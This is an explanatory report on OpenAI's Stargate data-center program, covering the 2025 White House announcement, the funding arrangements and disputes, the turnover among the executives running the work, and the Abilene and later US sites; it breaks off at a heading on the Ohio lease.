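# The OpenAI executives behind the Stargate data-center project in the United States

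## The January 2025 announcement and what was promised

Stargate is OpenAI's name for its effort to obtain data centers on a national scale in the United States. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, as a new company with four backers: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; SoftBank, a Japanese investment group; Oracle, an American software and cloud company; and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. The partners said they planned to invest $500 billion over four years. OpenAI has since extended the name to almost all of its large data-center projects, including many that other companies own and finance.

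Four people at OpenAI have led Stargate. Sam Altman, the chief executive, stood beside Trump at the announcement and has argued for the project in public since. Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, has helped lead the company's push for more computing power. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, has to work out how OpenAI pays for the project. Peter Hoeschele was the first head of Stargate and left OpenAI in April 2026.

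Data centers provide AI companies with computing power, which the industry calls compute. Most of it comes from specialized chips. OpenAI needs compute for training, the long calculation that produces a model, and for inference, running the finished model for users. Companies measure large data centers by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts.

For years OpenAI got its compute from Microsoft, its largest investor, which could therefore decide how fast OpenAI's supply grew. The Information reported that by the end of 2024 Altman was not getting enough server capacity to stay ahead of rivals. Tom's Hardware gives cost as one reason OpenAI wanted its own data centers, since renting from a cloud provider can be more expensive in the long run than owning.

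### The White House event

Trump announced Stargate in the Roosevelt Room on the first full day of his second term. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) introduced Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman; Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive; and Altman, whom he called "by far the leading expert." He said the project would invest "$500 billion at least" and create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately." He also promised to use emergency declarations so the companies could build power plants next to their data centers.

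Ellison and Son did most of the talking. Ellison said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, then talked about health records and cancer vaccines. Son recalled that he had come to see Trump in December with a promise to invest $100 billion, that Trump had urged him to make it $200 billion, and that he was now back with $500 billion. He said the partners had signed the day before and would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost the election.

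Altman spoke last and briefly. He called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and said it would create hundreds of thousands of jobs and allow artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical technology that matches human intelligence, to "get built here." He then thanked President Trump, saying "we wouldn't be able to do this without you." When Trump asked him what AI would do for medicine, Altman first deferred to the other two men, then predicted that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate." Son had named the investors, but nobody said how much each would put in, and no reporter asked. The reporters' questions were about pardons, tariffs and TikTok, apart from one about federal land for data centers.

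OpenAI and SoftBank issued a joint written announcement the same day. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised to "begin deploying $100 billion immediately" and to create "hundreds of thousands of American jobs." Its wording was more careful than Trump's, saying that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years. It also said the two companies were looking at further sites "as we finalize definitive agreements," which seems inconsistent with Son's remark that everyone had already signed. The partners had probably signed something preliminary and left the binding contracts for later.

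Trump also promised 100,000 jobs and the companies "hundreds of thousands," but neither gave a breakdown or a date. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk fumes as Trump's Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman* that many, if not most, of the jobs would be temporary construction work.

The speakers at the White House in January 2025 promised an amount of money but did not say how much capacity it would buy. Neither the White House transcript nor the January statement contains a figure in gigawatts. In a joint statement published by SoftBank (2025) that September, however, the partners referred to the "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January."

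### Who was to pay and who was to run it

Under the January statement, SoftBank took "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility," with Son as chairman. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), this meant that SoftBank would raise the debt and OpenAI would handle day-to-day operations. Oracle was an investor and would also build and operate the computing system with OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and the chip designer Arm were technology partners and put in no equity.

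The Financial Times reported that the venture would serve only OpenAI, according to Business Recorder, and the January statement had already described the infrastructure as being "for OpenAI."

The companies did not publish what each partner would contribute, but Altman told colleagues the day after the announcement that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion. He said OpenAI would hold 40% of the venture, which would act as a kind of extension of the company. The Information obtained his remarks and inferred from them that SoftBank would also hold 40%. Mishra (2025), in *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center*, noted that neither company immediately responded when Reuters asked about the figures.

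| Partner | Role in January 2025 | Reported equity | Reported stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Finance; Son as chairman | $19 billion | 40% (implied) |
| OpenAI | Operations; sole customer | $19 billion | 40% |
| Oracle | Investor; helps build and operate the system | $7 billion together with MGX, or $7 billion alone | Part of the remaining 20% |
| MGX | Investor | $7 billion together with Oracle, or $7 billion alone | Part of the remaining 20% |

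Accounts differ on how much Oracle and MGX were to invest. Some give $7 billion each, while Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, gives $7 billion for the two combined. The combined figure is more plausible if stakes are proportional to investment. If OpenAI and SoftBank each put in $19 billion for a 40% stake, total equity is $47.5 billion, which leaves $9.5 billion for all other investors, less than the $14 billion that Oracle and MGX would contribute at $7 billion each.

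On either version, the partners' equity falls far short of the $500 billion announced. If the $7 billion is a combined figure, the four partners had pledged $45 billion, which is less than half of the first $100 billion and 9% of the total. If it is $7 billion each, they had pledged $52 billion, or a little over 10% of the total. The remaining $450 billion or so would have to come from new investors, further money from the existing ones, and borrowing. Developers routinely borrow most of the cost of a large building, so a small equity share is not alarming in itself. But lenders have to believe that the tenant will pay, and OpenAI, the tenant, was losing money. According to Data Center Dynamics, it had raised about $20 billion in its history, some of it as cloud computing credits, which was barely more than its $19 billion share of Stargate.

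In a case like this, lenders often want a backstop, which is a third party's promise to cover payments or losses if the borrower or tenant cannot. The January statement did not include one. The $500 billion was a compute commitment, meaning planned or contracted spending on compute, not money already spent or capacity already built.

### The plans that came before

The name "Stargate" predates the company. In March 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data-center project, with a supercomputer of that name due to start in 2028. RTÉ mentioned that report on the day of the White House event but could not tell whether the new venture was an update of the old plan.

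By then OpenAI had started to look beyond Microsoft. In mid-2024 it arranged to run some of its work on Microsoft's cloud software inside Oracle's data centers because, Meyer writes, it needed more specialized chips than Microsoft was apparently willing or able to provide. In a Washington Post op-ed that year, Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" in the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, and in a September essay he called for cheap and abundant computing power, as To Vima recounts.

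The partners had worked on the Stargate deal for months before the November election. Meanwhile, Altman "quietly worked his way into Trump's inner circle," according to a Business Standard account based on interviews with more than a dozen people. A few days before the inauguration, he spoke with Trump by phone for 25 minutes. Altman said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to three people familiar with the call cited by The Japan Times (2025). He sat in the overflow room at the inauguration and stood beside the president the next day.

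This history makes it hard to take the tributes to Trump literally. Son said the partners would not have decided to go ahead without Trump's victory, and Altman said they could not do it without him, but the negotiations and the construction in Texas both began before the election. Axios judged that the money "would likely have flowed regardless of who occupied the White House." The companies made the decision to build and let Trump announce it, though his promised help with electricity may have been worth something to them.

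They still needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of data infrastructure since 2019, and on the day of the announcement Microsoft (2025) disclosed new terms. The terms replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI building additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models." It gave up less than the headlines suggested, because its contract ran to 2030, other companies could still connect their software to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI had just made a large new commitment to buy capacity there.

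Meyer inferred that Microsoft had passed on Stargate because Oracle was supplying the capacity. That seems right, though Microsoft did not say so. Microsoft and OpenAI have since amended their agreement again, and Microsoft now calls itself OpenAI's "primary cloud partner."

### Musk's charge and Altman's reply

Elon Musk attacked the plan almost at once. The investors "don't actually have the money," he wrote on his social network, X. "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." Musk had founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015, then fallen out with Altman, sued, and started a competing company, xAI. But he had also bankrolled Trump's campaign and was leading the new administration's cost-cutting office, so it was odd for him to criticize a plan the president had just announced.

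Altman replied on January 22. "Wrong, as you surely know," he wrote, and invited Musk to see the first site, which he said was "already under way." He added that what is good for the country "isn't always what's optimal for your companies." Meyer reports that SoftBank declined to comment on Musk's claim.

Musk named no source and had an obvious commercial interest in the answer. But Altman's reply did not refute him, because the building site in Abilene showed only that someone was paying for construction, not that SoftBank was. Crusoe, one of the site's developers, later told Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter sharply critical of OpenAI, that SoftBank had not helped fund the construction. The $19 billion that Altman mentioned to colleagues the same day does not refute Musk either, because a company can commit $19 billion while holding less than $10 billion of it.

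Later events supported Musk on whether the money was ready. Sherwood News' *Rising ambitions and skyrocketing costs* (2025) summarizes Bloomberg reports that SoftBank was seeking a $16.5 billion bridge loan for the project in March 2025 and that the "immediate" $100 billion had still not materialized in May. The delay does not show that the partners could never have raised the money, only that "immediately" was wrong.

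### One name, two things

Much of the conflicting news about Stargate arises because the name refers to two things. One is Stargate LLC, the joint venture that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced in January 2025. The other is the Stargate program, which covers all the large data-center projects OpenAI calls Stargate, whoever owns or finances them. Much of the program is leased capacity, meaning data centers or servers that OpenAI pays another company to use.

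The January statement blurred the distinction between the new company and the construction project. It introduced the company and, two paragraphs later, described "the buildout" as under way in Texas, where Oracle and Crusoe had been at work since well before the company existed. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the Stargate name to a 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle while saying that SoftBank was financing none of the new capacity. The commentator M.G. Siegler noted the mismatch at the time. By September, its executives were telling Reuters that Stargate covered almost all of OpenAI's work on chips and data centers, including projects that had started months before the announcement, as Seetharaman and Wang reported from Abilene. The partners' joint statement that week called it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform."

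Where's Your Ed At concluded that OpenAI and SoftBank were deliberately misleading the public, since Abilene had nothing to do with the joint venture and Oracle's chief executive had said that the venture had not been formed. The facts about funding are correct, but it is harder to establish whether anyone set out to deceive, and by September OpenAI was openly telling reporters that it had widened the term "Stargate." The wider meaning still benefited OpenAI, because projects that SoftBank had not paid for could now count toward the $500 billion.

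In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in practice given up on the joint venture, and quoted the company's description of Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy." At the end of the month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. The reports are consistent because OpenAI had dropped the joint venture but signed the contracts under the Stargate program.

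## Who has run the project inside OpenAI

Altman spoke for Stargate at the White House, but Greg Brockman was responsible for getting it built and remained so when OpenAI widened his role in 2026. The people under him have changed almost completely. In 2026, OpenAI lost the first head of Stargate, the executive who oversaw construction, the head of data centers, and the infrastructure chief it had hired from Intel to unite their teams.

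### The division of labor in 2025

*Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune profile of Brockman, describes how the executives divided the work. Altman set the ambition and promoted it publicly. Brockman negotiated with chipmakers and oversaw the chips, data centers and software. Peter Hoeschele headed the Stargate team and reported to Brockman. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 GW of compute, while its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year.

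Friar's part was the financing. SoftBank's responsibility covered only the joint venture, so OpenAI had to find the money for leased capacity itself.

Hoeschele told Goldman that when OpenAI is at its best, Altman lays out the vision and Brockman "is making it a reality." An anonymous Washington consultant with friends who used to work at OpenAI gave a similar but less flattering description, saying that Brockman "does not go sideways with Sam on company strategy," especially on partnerships. The consultant was speaking secondhand.

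Vision and execution overlapped somewhat, though. Hoeschele also recalled asking, about three years earlier, how much compute OpenAI would really need. He said Brockman had "always been the voice" for building on a very large scale. So some of the ambition Altman presented in public came from Brockman.

### Brockman's return

A year earlier, it was unclear whether Brockman had a future at OpenAI. He had more or less run the company until Altman became chief executive in 2019, according to Goldman. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it also removed Brockman as a director. Both men were soon back at work, but in August 2024 Brockman began a leave of several months. News outlets reported that he and Altman had agreed to the leave because his demanding style was causing tension within teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that Brockman himself had decided to take the break and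 had told the whole company he would return.

Brockman returned in November 2024 to a new role, worked out with Altman, focused on "significant technical challenges." Within weeks he was leading a new group called Scaling, which combined engineers from OpenAI's research and product teams. He told Goldman that its job was to make sure OpenAI had the computing power it needed and got the most out of it, both for training new models and for running ChatGPT. The White House announcement came about two months later. Since Brockman already led the group that used the computing power, it made sense for him to secure more of it.

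By July 2025 he had also hired several well-known engineers from rivals and other technology companies. Two of them later took over parts of the data-center work: Uday Ruddarraju, who had headed infrastructure engineering at Musk's xAI, and Spas Lazarov, a former director of data-center engineering at Apple.

Former colleagues gave Goldman a mixed picture of working for Brockman. One engineer chose carefully whom to assign to Brockman's projects, "because you weren't going to be sleeping." Another former employee said Brockman works around people when things move too slowly, and called him "very much an ends-over-means kind of person."

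Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, made a more serious allegation. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, he sent the board a document before Altman's firing that laid out concerns about Brockman's "alleged bullying." Sutskever acknowledged in an October 2025 deposition that the document existed. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the claims "aren't true," that Sutskever had signed the petition to reinstate both men, and that the board's independent review had found them to be the right leaders.

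That reply flatly denied Sutskever's allegations but did not address the other former employees' accounts. Its two supporting points are weak. Someone can want a colleague back and still have complained about him, and a finding that Brockman was the right leader does not show how he treated people. The public evidence does not settle that question either. The accounts of his pace and impatience are easier to accept, because people who admire him describe the same thing.

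### The AMD deal

Brockman's admirers include Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips. In early October 2025 she and Brockman announced a multiyear partnership worth tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI would install hundreds of thousands of AMD chips drawing roughly 6 GW, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate. In return for buying the chips, OpenAI got an option to acquire up to 10% of AMD.

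Su told Goldman that the negotiations were unlike any she had held with other potential partners. She said chip partnerships usually grow in stages, with the companies starting with something modest and then doing "something a little bigger." Brockman wanted to agree on the full size at the outset. "I think Greg was like, 'Failure is not an option,'" Su recalled. She also praised his "maniacal focus" on getting enough compute.

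Asking for all 6 GW at once probably gave Brockman more bargaining power, since a chipmaker has little reason to offer an option on a tenth of its shares for a trial order. The option works somewhat like a discount, because OpenAI can recover part of what it spends on chips if AMD's shares rise. They rose 24% on the day of the announcement. The approach is also riskier than the usual one, because neither company sees how a small first stage goes before agreeing to the rest. It is less clear how firm the 6 GW is, since a later account of the deal describes it as "up to" that amount.

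Hoeschele called Brockman "some of the secret sauce" in bringing deals together and getting partners to the point of an announcement, and said Brockman worked closely with Su and with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Both Su and Hoeschele had reasons to be generous, since Su had just won an enormous customer and Hoeschele was talking about his boss. But Su's description of how the talks differed from the usual kind is specific, and the size of the deal supports it.

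Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that month that related-party transactions among OpenAI and its suppliers were an "unhealthy part" of the AI business. Goldman treats the AMD deal as less circular than the one with Nvidia, in which OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips while Nvidia takes a stake in OpenAI and has reportedly discussed a backstop for OpenAI's loans. Under the AMD deal, OpenAI may end up owning part of AMD, so AMD doesn't have to invest in its own customer, but it still depends on OpenAI being able to pay.

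### Katti and the three teams

On November 10, 2025, Intel announced that its chief technology and AI officer, Sachin Katti, had left for OpenAI. Brockman wrote that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure," according to Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025). Katti had spent much of his career in academia and co-founded two networking companies.

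At that point several infrastructure leaders reported directly to Brockman, and each ran a project of their own. Hoeschele had one data-center team. Chris Malone, an engineer who had worked at Google and Meta, had another. On March 16, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had reorganized the work by function after deciding to rent more servers from cloud companies and build less itself. Deep News' *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*, an unsigned article that closely matches that report, lists the three new teams and their heads:

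- **Technical design.** Malone and Adrian Caulfield, a former Microsoft engineering head, shared this team. It decided how large OpenAI's server clusters should be and where to put them, and redesigned them to suit its models.
- **Commercial partnerships.** Hoeschele ran the agreements with cloud providers such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, and with chip companies including AMD and Cerebras.
- **Facilities.** Nick Saddock, a former data-center director at Alphabet, managed the sites that other companies were building for OpenAI and worked with them to get servers running quickly.

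All three teams now answered to Katti, and Katti answered to Brockman. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's work on its own chips, stayed outside the new structure and also reported to Brockman. The change left Brockman with fewer people to manage directly, narrowed Hoeschele's job, and put another executive between him and Brockman.

### The departures

Keith Heyde, who had overseen the physical construction of Stargate data centers, had already gone by then. Saddock took over his work.

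On April 9, less than four weeks after its article on the new structure, The Information reported that Hoeschele had left. Anuj Saharan, who helped lead the compute group, and Shamez Hemani, who worked on business development and planning for compute, had told staff that they were leaving too. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) soon corrected early reports that all three were joining the same startup. The timing suggests that the reorganization or the retreat from building contributed to their departures, but that is a guess.

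Later accounts mix up who went with Hoeschele. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) repeats a Data Center Dynamics list that names Heyde instead of Saharan. The Information and Bloomberg, which reported the move as it happened, both name Saharan, and their version is more reliable.

Malone left in August, and OpenAI confirmed his departure on August 24 without giving a reason. He had joined in March 2025, so he had served 17 months and perhaps a few weeks more. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* rounds this to 17 months, while Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*, rounds it to 18.

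It is also unclear when Malone's reporting line changed. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, suggests that he had moved from Brockman to Katti only weeks before he left. The change more likely came in March, since Katti was in charge of all the Stargate teams by then. OpenAI's statement to CNBC that it had reorganized the infrastructure group "earlier this year" also fits the earlier date.

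OpenAI divided Malone's responsibilities among three people rather than appoint a new head of data centers, according to TechRadar. Ruddarraju led the data-center team, Lazarov led data-center engineering, and Brent Mayo, who had also come from xAI, ran construction and delivery. TechRadar mentions a chief technology officer for compute whom OpenAI would not identify. This was also Ruddarraju, who had announced his appointment on LinkedIn in July, as Outlook Business' *Indian-Origin Tech Leader Uday Ruddaraju is New CTO, Compute at OpenAI* reported at the time.

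On October 14 OpenAI put Ruddarraju in charge of both compute and infrastructure, and Katti said he was leaving "to build something new." Kumar (2026), in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”*, gives November 15 as Katti's last day, after which he was to stay on as an adviser. Katti had been at OpenAI for about a year and had led the Stargate teams for about seven months. In his farewell post he wrote that the company had secured "double-digit gigawatts" of new capacity in that year, including the Georgia and Ohio projects he oversaw.

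Ruddarraju and Katti have different strengths. Ruddarraju is an engineer who worked on the 100,000-chip training run for xAI's Grok 3 model. According to Constantin, he credited Katti with "maintaining the commercial partnerships" and said he would now have to spend more time on that side himself. The business leaders who worked under Katti kept their jobs, which should help. If Ruddarraju also inherited Katti's reporting line, he reports to Brockman.

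### Brockman's wider job

In April 2026, as the teams under him were changing, Brockman also began running OpenAI's products, filling in for Fidji Simo, who was on leave. On May 15 OpenAI made him head of product strategy "in addition to his work on AI infrastructure," according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). He merged ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the service for outside developers into one organization. He kept responsibility for Stargate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*.

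Simo stepped down in July. CNBC then called Brockman the "new second-in-command at OpenAI," according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). An organization chart that The Information updated on July 16 shows Brockman reporting to Altman. According to its notes, he spends most of his time writing code, but this is hard to reconcile with his other work that summer and may be left over from an earlier version.

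At a July roundtable, Brockman told reporters that he had been "very focused" on compute and on building models the year before, but was now concentrating on the "compute-powered economy," according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). He was meeting more customers and rebuilding the company's leadership before its IPO. So although he kept formal responsibility for infrastructure, Katti and later Ruddarraju probably did more of the daily work than Hoeschele and Malone had in 2025, when Brockman was closing the deals himself.

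Some investors worried about how many executives were leaving. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI data centres chief Chris Malone exits amid executive departures*, Brockman told CNBC that the exits were not "actually that atypical" and that people notice them because OpenAI is so much in the spotlight. He may be right about the company as a whole. Business Insider had counted 13 senior departures in 2026 by August 21, and Malone's was the 14th, but it is hard to tell whether that is unusual without figures for comparable companies. Brockman was also behind at least one of the exits. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that he called the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end.

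His answer is less convincing for infrastructure. Hoeschele and Malone, who had each run a data-center team for him, had both left by the end of August, and the executive he had put above them left within three months. The Next Web argued after Malone left that such departures hurt a data-center program more than a sales team, because individuals hold the relationships with utilities, planning authorities and builders, and the contracts run for years. That seems right. OpenAI limited the damage in October by promoting someone who had been at the company for 15 months.

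Friar remained chief financial officer throughout. She, Brockman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, took over Simo's responsibilities, according to a Bloomberg report cited by PYMNTS. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a stock-market listing, originally planned for 2026. In August Friar told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. The listing matters to Stargate because OpenAI will have to publicly describe its compute commitments and their risks.

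The table gives the main posts as of early December 2026.

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | Since before Stargate |
| President, responsible for infrastructure | Greg Brockman | Back from leave November 2024; also product strategy since May 2026 |
| Chief financial officer | Sarah Friar | Since before Stargate; part of Simo's duties since July 2026 |
| Head of the Stargate team | Peter Hoeschele | In post in 2025; commercial partnerships by March 2026; left by April 9, 2026 |
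| Construction of Stargate sites | Keith Heyde | Left by mid-March 2026; Nick Saddock took over |
| Head of data centers | Chris Malone | March 2025 to August 2026; three people share the work |
| Head of infrastructure | Sachin Katti | November 2025 to fall 2026; all Stargate teams from March 2026 |
| Head of compute and infrastructure | Uday Ruddarraju | Since October 2026; chief technology officer for compute from July 2026 |

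## Abilene and the later US sites

By early December 2026, OpenAI had one US data center known to be running under the Stargate name, in Abilene, Texas, and eight more sites planned or under construction. OpenAI does not own the Abilene buildings or the chips in them, and it will rent most of the later sites too.

Companies describe the size of these sites by either IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, or total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and other overhead. They often do not say which they mean. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, puts total facility power 20% to 50% above IT power.

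### Abilene

Lancium, a former cryptocurrency miner, owns the Abilene land and leased it to Crusoe, which also moved into data centers from cryptocurrency. According to BeBeez, Crusoe initially planned in 2024 to build 200 megawatts (MW) there for Oracle, so OpenAI joined a project that already existed. Crusoe developed the buildings in a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. In May 2025 JPMorgan Chase agreed to lend $2.3 billion for the project. Oracle leases the buildings and owns the Nvidia chips inside, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use the chips.

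Under this arrangement Oracle is the tenant, so it presumably owes the developers rent even if OpenAI stops paying for the computers. That probably made the buildings much easier to finance than if OpenAI were the tenant, but it also leaves Oracle with a large risk. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 14 times the JPMorgan loan. Much of that cost is presumably for chips.

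Crusoe began vertical construction of the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operational. Cleanview, in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, calls this the fastest timeline it has measured. Epoch AI thinks only the first building was fully running by then and dates the second to late December. The Information, as cited by Cleanview, reported that the site went offline for days at a time that winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

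It is hard to tell from outside when a building starts operating. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI counted four of the eight buildings as operational in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to two, according to its *Changelog*.

On September 10, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with a combined 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the site to its full 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW in total. It based that date on Building 8's progress in March, assuming that work would continue as fast as it had on Building 3. Oracle gave no date for either building, so 618 MW is well supported and 824 MW is a reasonable guess. Abilene ranks third by IT power among the AI data centers Epoch AI tracks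 if it has reached 824 MW, but no higher than fifth if it is still at 618 MW.

OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but canceled the expansion in March 2026 and, according to Epoch AI, decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW site. The cancellation therefore suggests only that OpenAI no longer wanted this expansion, not that demand for data centers was weak.

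### The other sites announced in 2025

On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites: Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a then-unnamed Midwestern site, later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. With Abilene and other projects, these brought the total to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reports that the money was to be invested over three years. The same article lists 5.5 GW for Abilene alone, more than four times the site's planned size, but that figure probably covers several Oracle sites together.

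At the time, nearly all of the 7 GW was still a plan. The Michigan site followed about a month later.

Oracle is to own the chips in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Shackelford County, as it does in Abilene. Much of the capacity at these sites comes from the 4.5 GW agreement of July 2025, which is worth $30 billion a year to Oracle, according to TechRadar's *Stargate is back on*.

Vantage, a data-center developer, is putting up ten buildings in Shackelford County, about 20 km from Abilene. It originally expected to hand over the first in late 2026, but a state filing lists February 2027 as the completion date. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment and expects the building to be running in August 2027. Together, the ten buildings would provide 1.4 GW of IT power by November 2028.

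Power for the campus became more certain in November 2026, when Texas gave the energy company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the previous permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs.

STACK Infrastructure is developing four large buildings in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, also with on-site gas power. Generating power on-site lets developers avoid long waits for a grid connection but makes them dependent on the gas supply. In July 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis warned that trouble supplying gas to the fuel cells could delay the campus by a year or two, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, still projects completion at the end of 2028. If SemiAnalysis is right, the site will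 miss the original four-year schedule.

Vantage is also building the Port Washington campus in Wisconsin, and Related Digital is building three large halls in Saline Township, Michigan. Both sites will draw power from the grid, and Epoch AI expects both to be finished at the end of 2028.

Ticong (2025), in *Michigan Secures 'The Largest Economic Project in History' From OpenAI, Oracle*, reports a cost of $7 billion for the Michigan site, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* estimates $37.4 billion. The difference probably depends mostly on whether the chips are included.

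In Milam County, SB Energy, a SoftBank company, owns the land and both buildings. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that an OpenAI affiliate holds 15-year leases on them. OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), so OpenAI is now part-owner of the company that leases it the site. Under plans announced in 2025, SoftBank will own the computing hardware.

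The Lordstown site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn make servers and data-center equipment. In late 2025, WFMJ's *Michigan secures new data center, joining Lordstown in AI race* reported that the Lordstown data center should be operational in 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI found some cleared land but no large data center under construction, and it expects no more than 0.3 GW from the site.

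### Why OpenAI turned to leasing

OpenAI had planned to own much more. After the White House announcement, its employees traveled the country looking for sites for campuses of roughly 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers, so it took control of hardware*, citing The Information, reports that the company spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers but could not borrow on competitive terms. Lenders were wary of a company losing so much cash, according to Chen, who also relies on The Information.

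The joint venture could have solved this problem, since SoftBank had taken financial responsibility for it, but the partners could not agree on how to proceed. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had not settled several key terms, including how many data centers would go on sites tied to SB Energy, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In August Bloomberg reported that the project had not started and had raised no money toward the $500 billion. By February 2026, according to Chen's summary of The Information, the venture still had no dedicated team and no facilities under development, and the partners were deadlocked over leadership, structure and who would pay.

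OpenAI has described the project more positively. In July 2025 it wrote that it was "moving quickly on site assessments" with SoftBank. In April 2026, after the Financial Times reported that the joint venture had ended, it responded that Stargate was an umbrella term. OpenAI (2026) also pointed to a practical advantage of leasing in its announcement of the Ohio project, saying that it would start paying only as completed capacity became available.

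That is an advantage for a company short of cash, because someone else has to raise the construction money and OpenAI does not pay rent on unfinished buildings. Tom's Hardware also calls the change sensible but says it caused chaos among OpenAI's partners. But OpenAI does not explain why it first tried to own data centers. The press accounts do, and they are credible even though two of them rest on a single outlet. If OpenAI could borrow cheaply on its own credit, a chipmaker would not have had to guarantee its lease in Ohio.

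SoftBank is still a partner, but it now takes part mainly through SB Energy, which develops sites and rents them to OpenAI.

### Georgia

In July 2026, three months after the Financial Times report, OpenAI announced Project Camellia, a data center in Effingham County, near Savannah. It is the first data center whose design and development OpenAI is leading, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center* (2026). It will have four buildings on 1,400 acres. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* says that Georgia Power will supply 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032.

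The full cost is uncertain. OpenAI plans to invest $20 billion to qualify for an incentive package, and county leaders cite the same figure. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) cites a separate estimate that Katti gave Bloomberg. eWeek, also citing Bloomberg, reports that the full cost could exceed $30 billion.

Even the $30 billion figure probably excludes the chips. Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). At that rate, filling the Georgia site with computers would bring the total well above $100 billion.

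OpenAI now leases most of its capacity, but it is still trying to develop one very large site itself. To do that, it will have to raise the kind of sum it could not borrow on good terms in 2025.

### The Ohio lease

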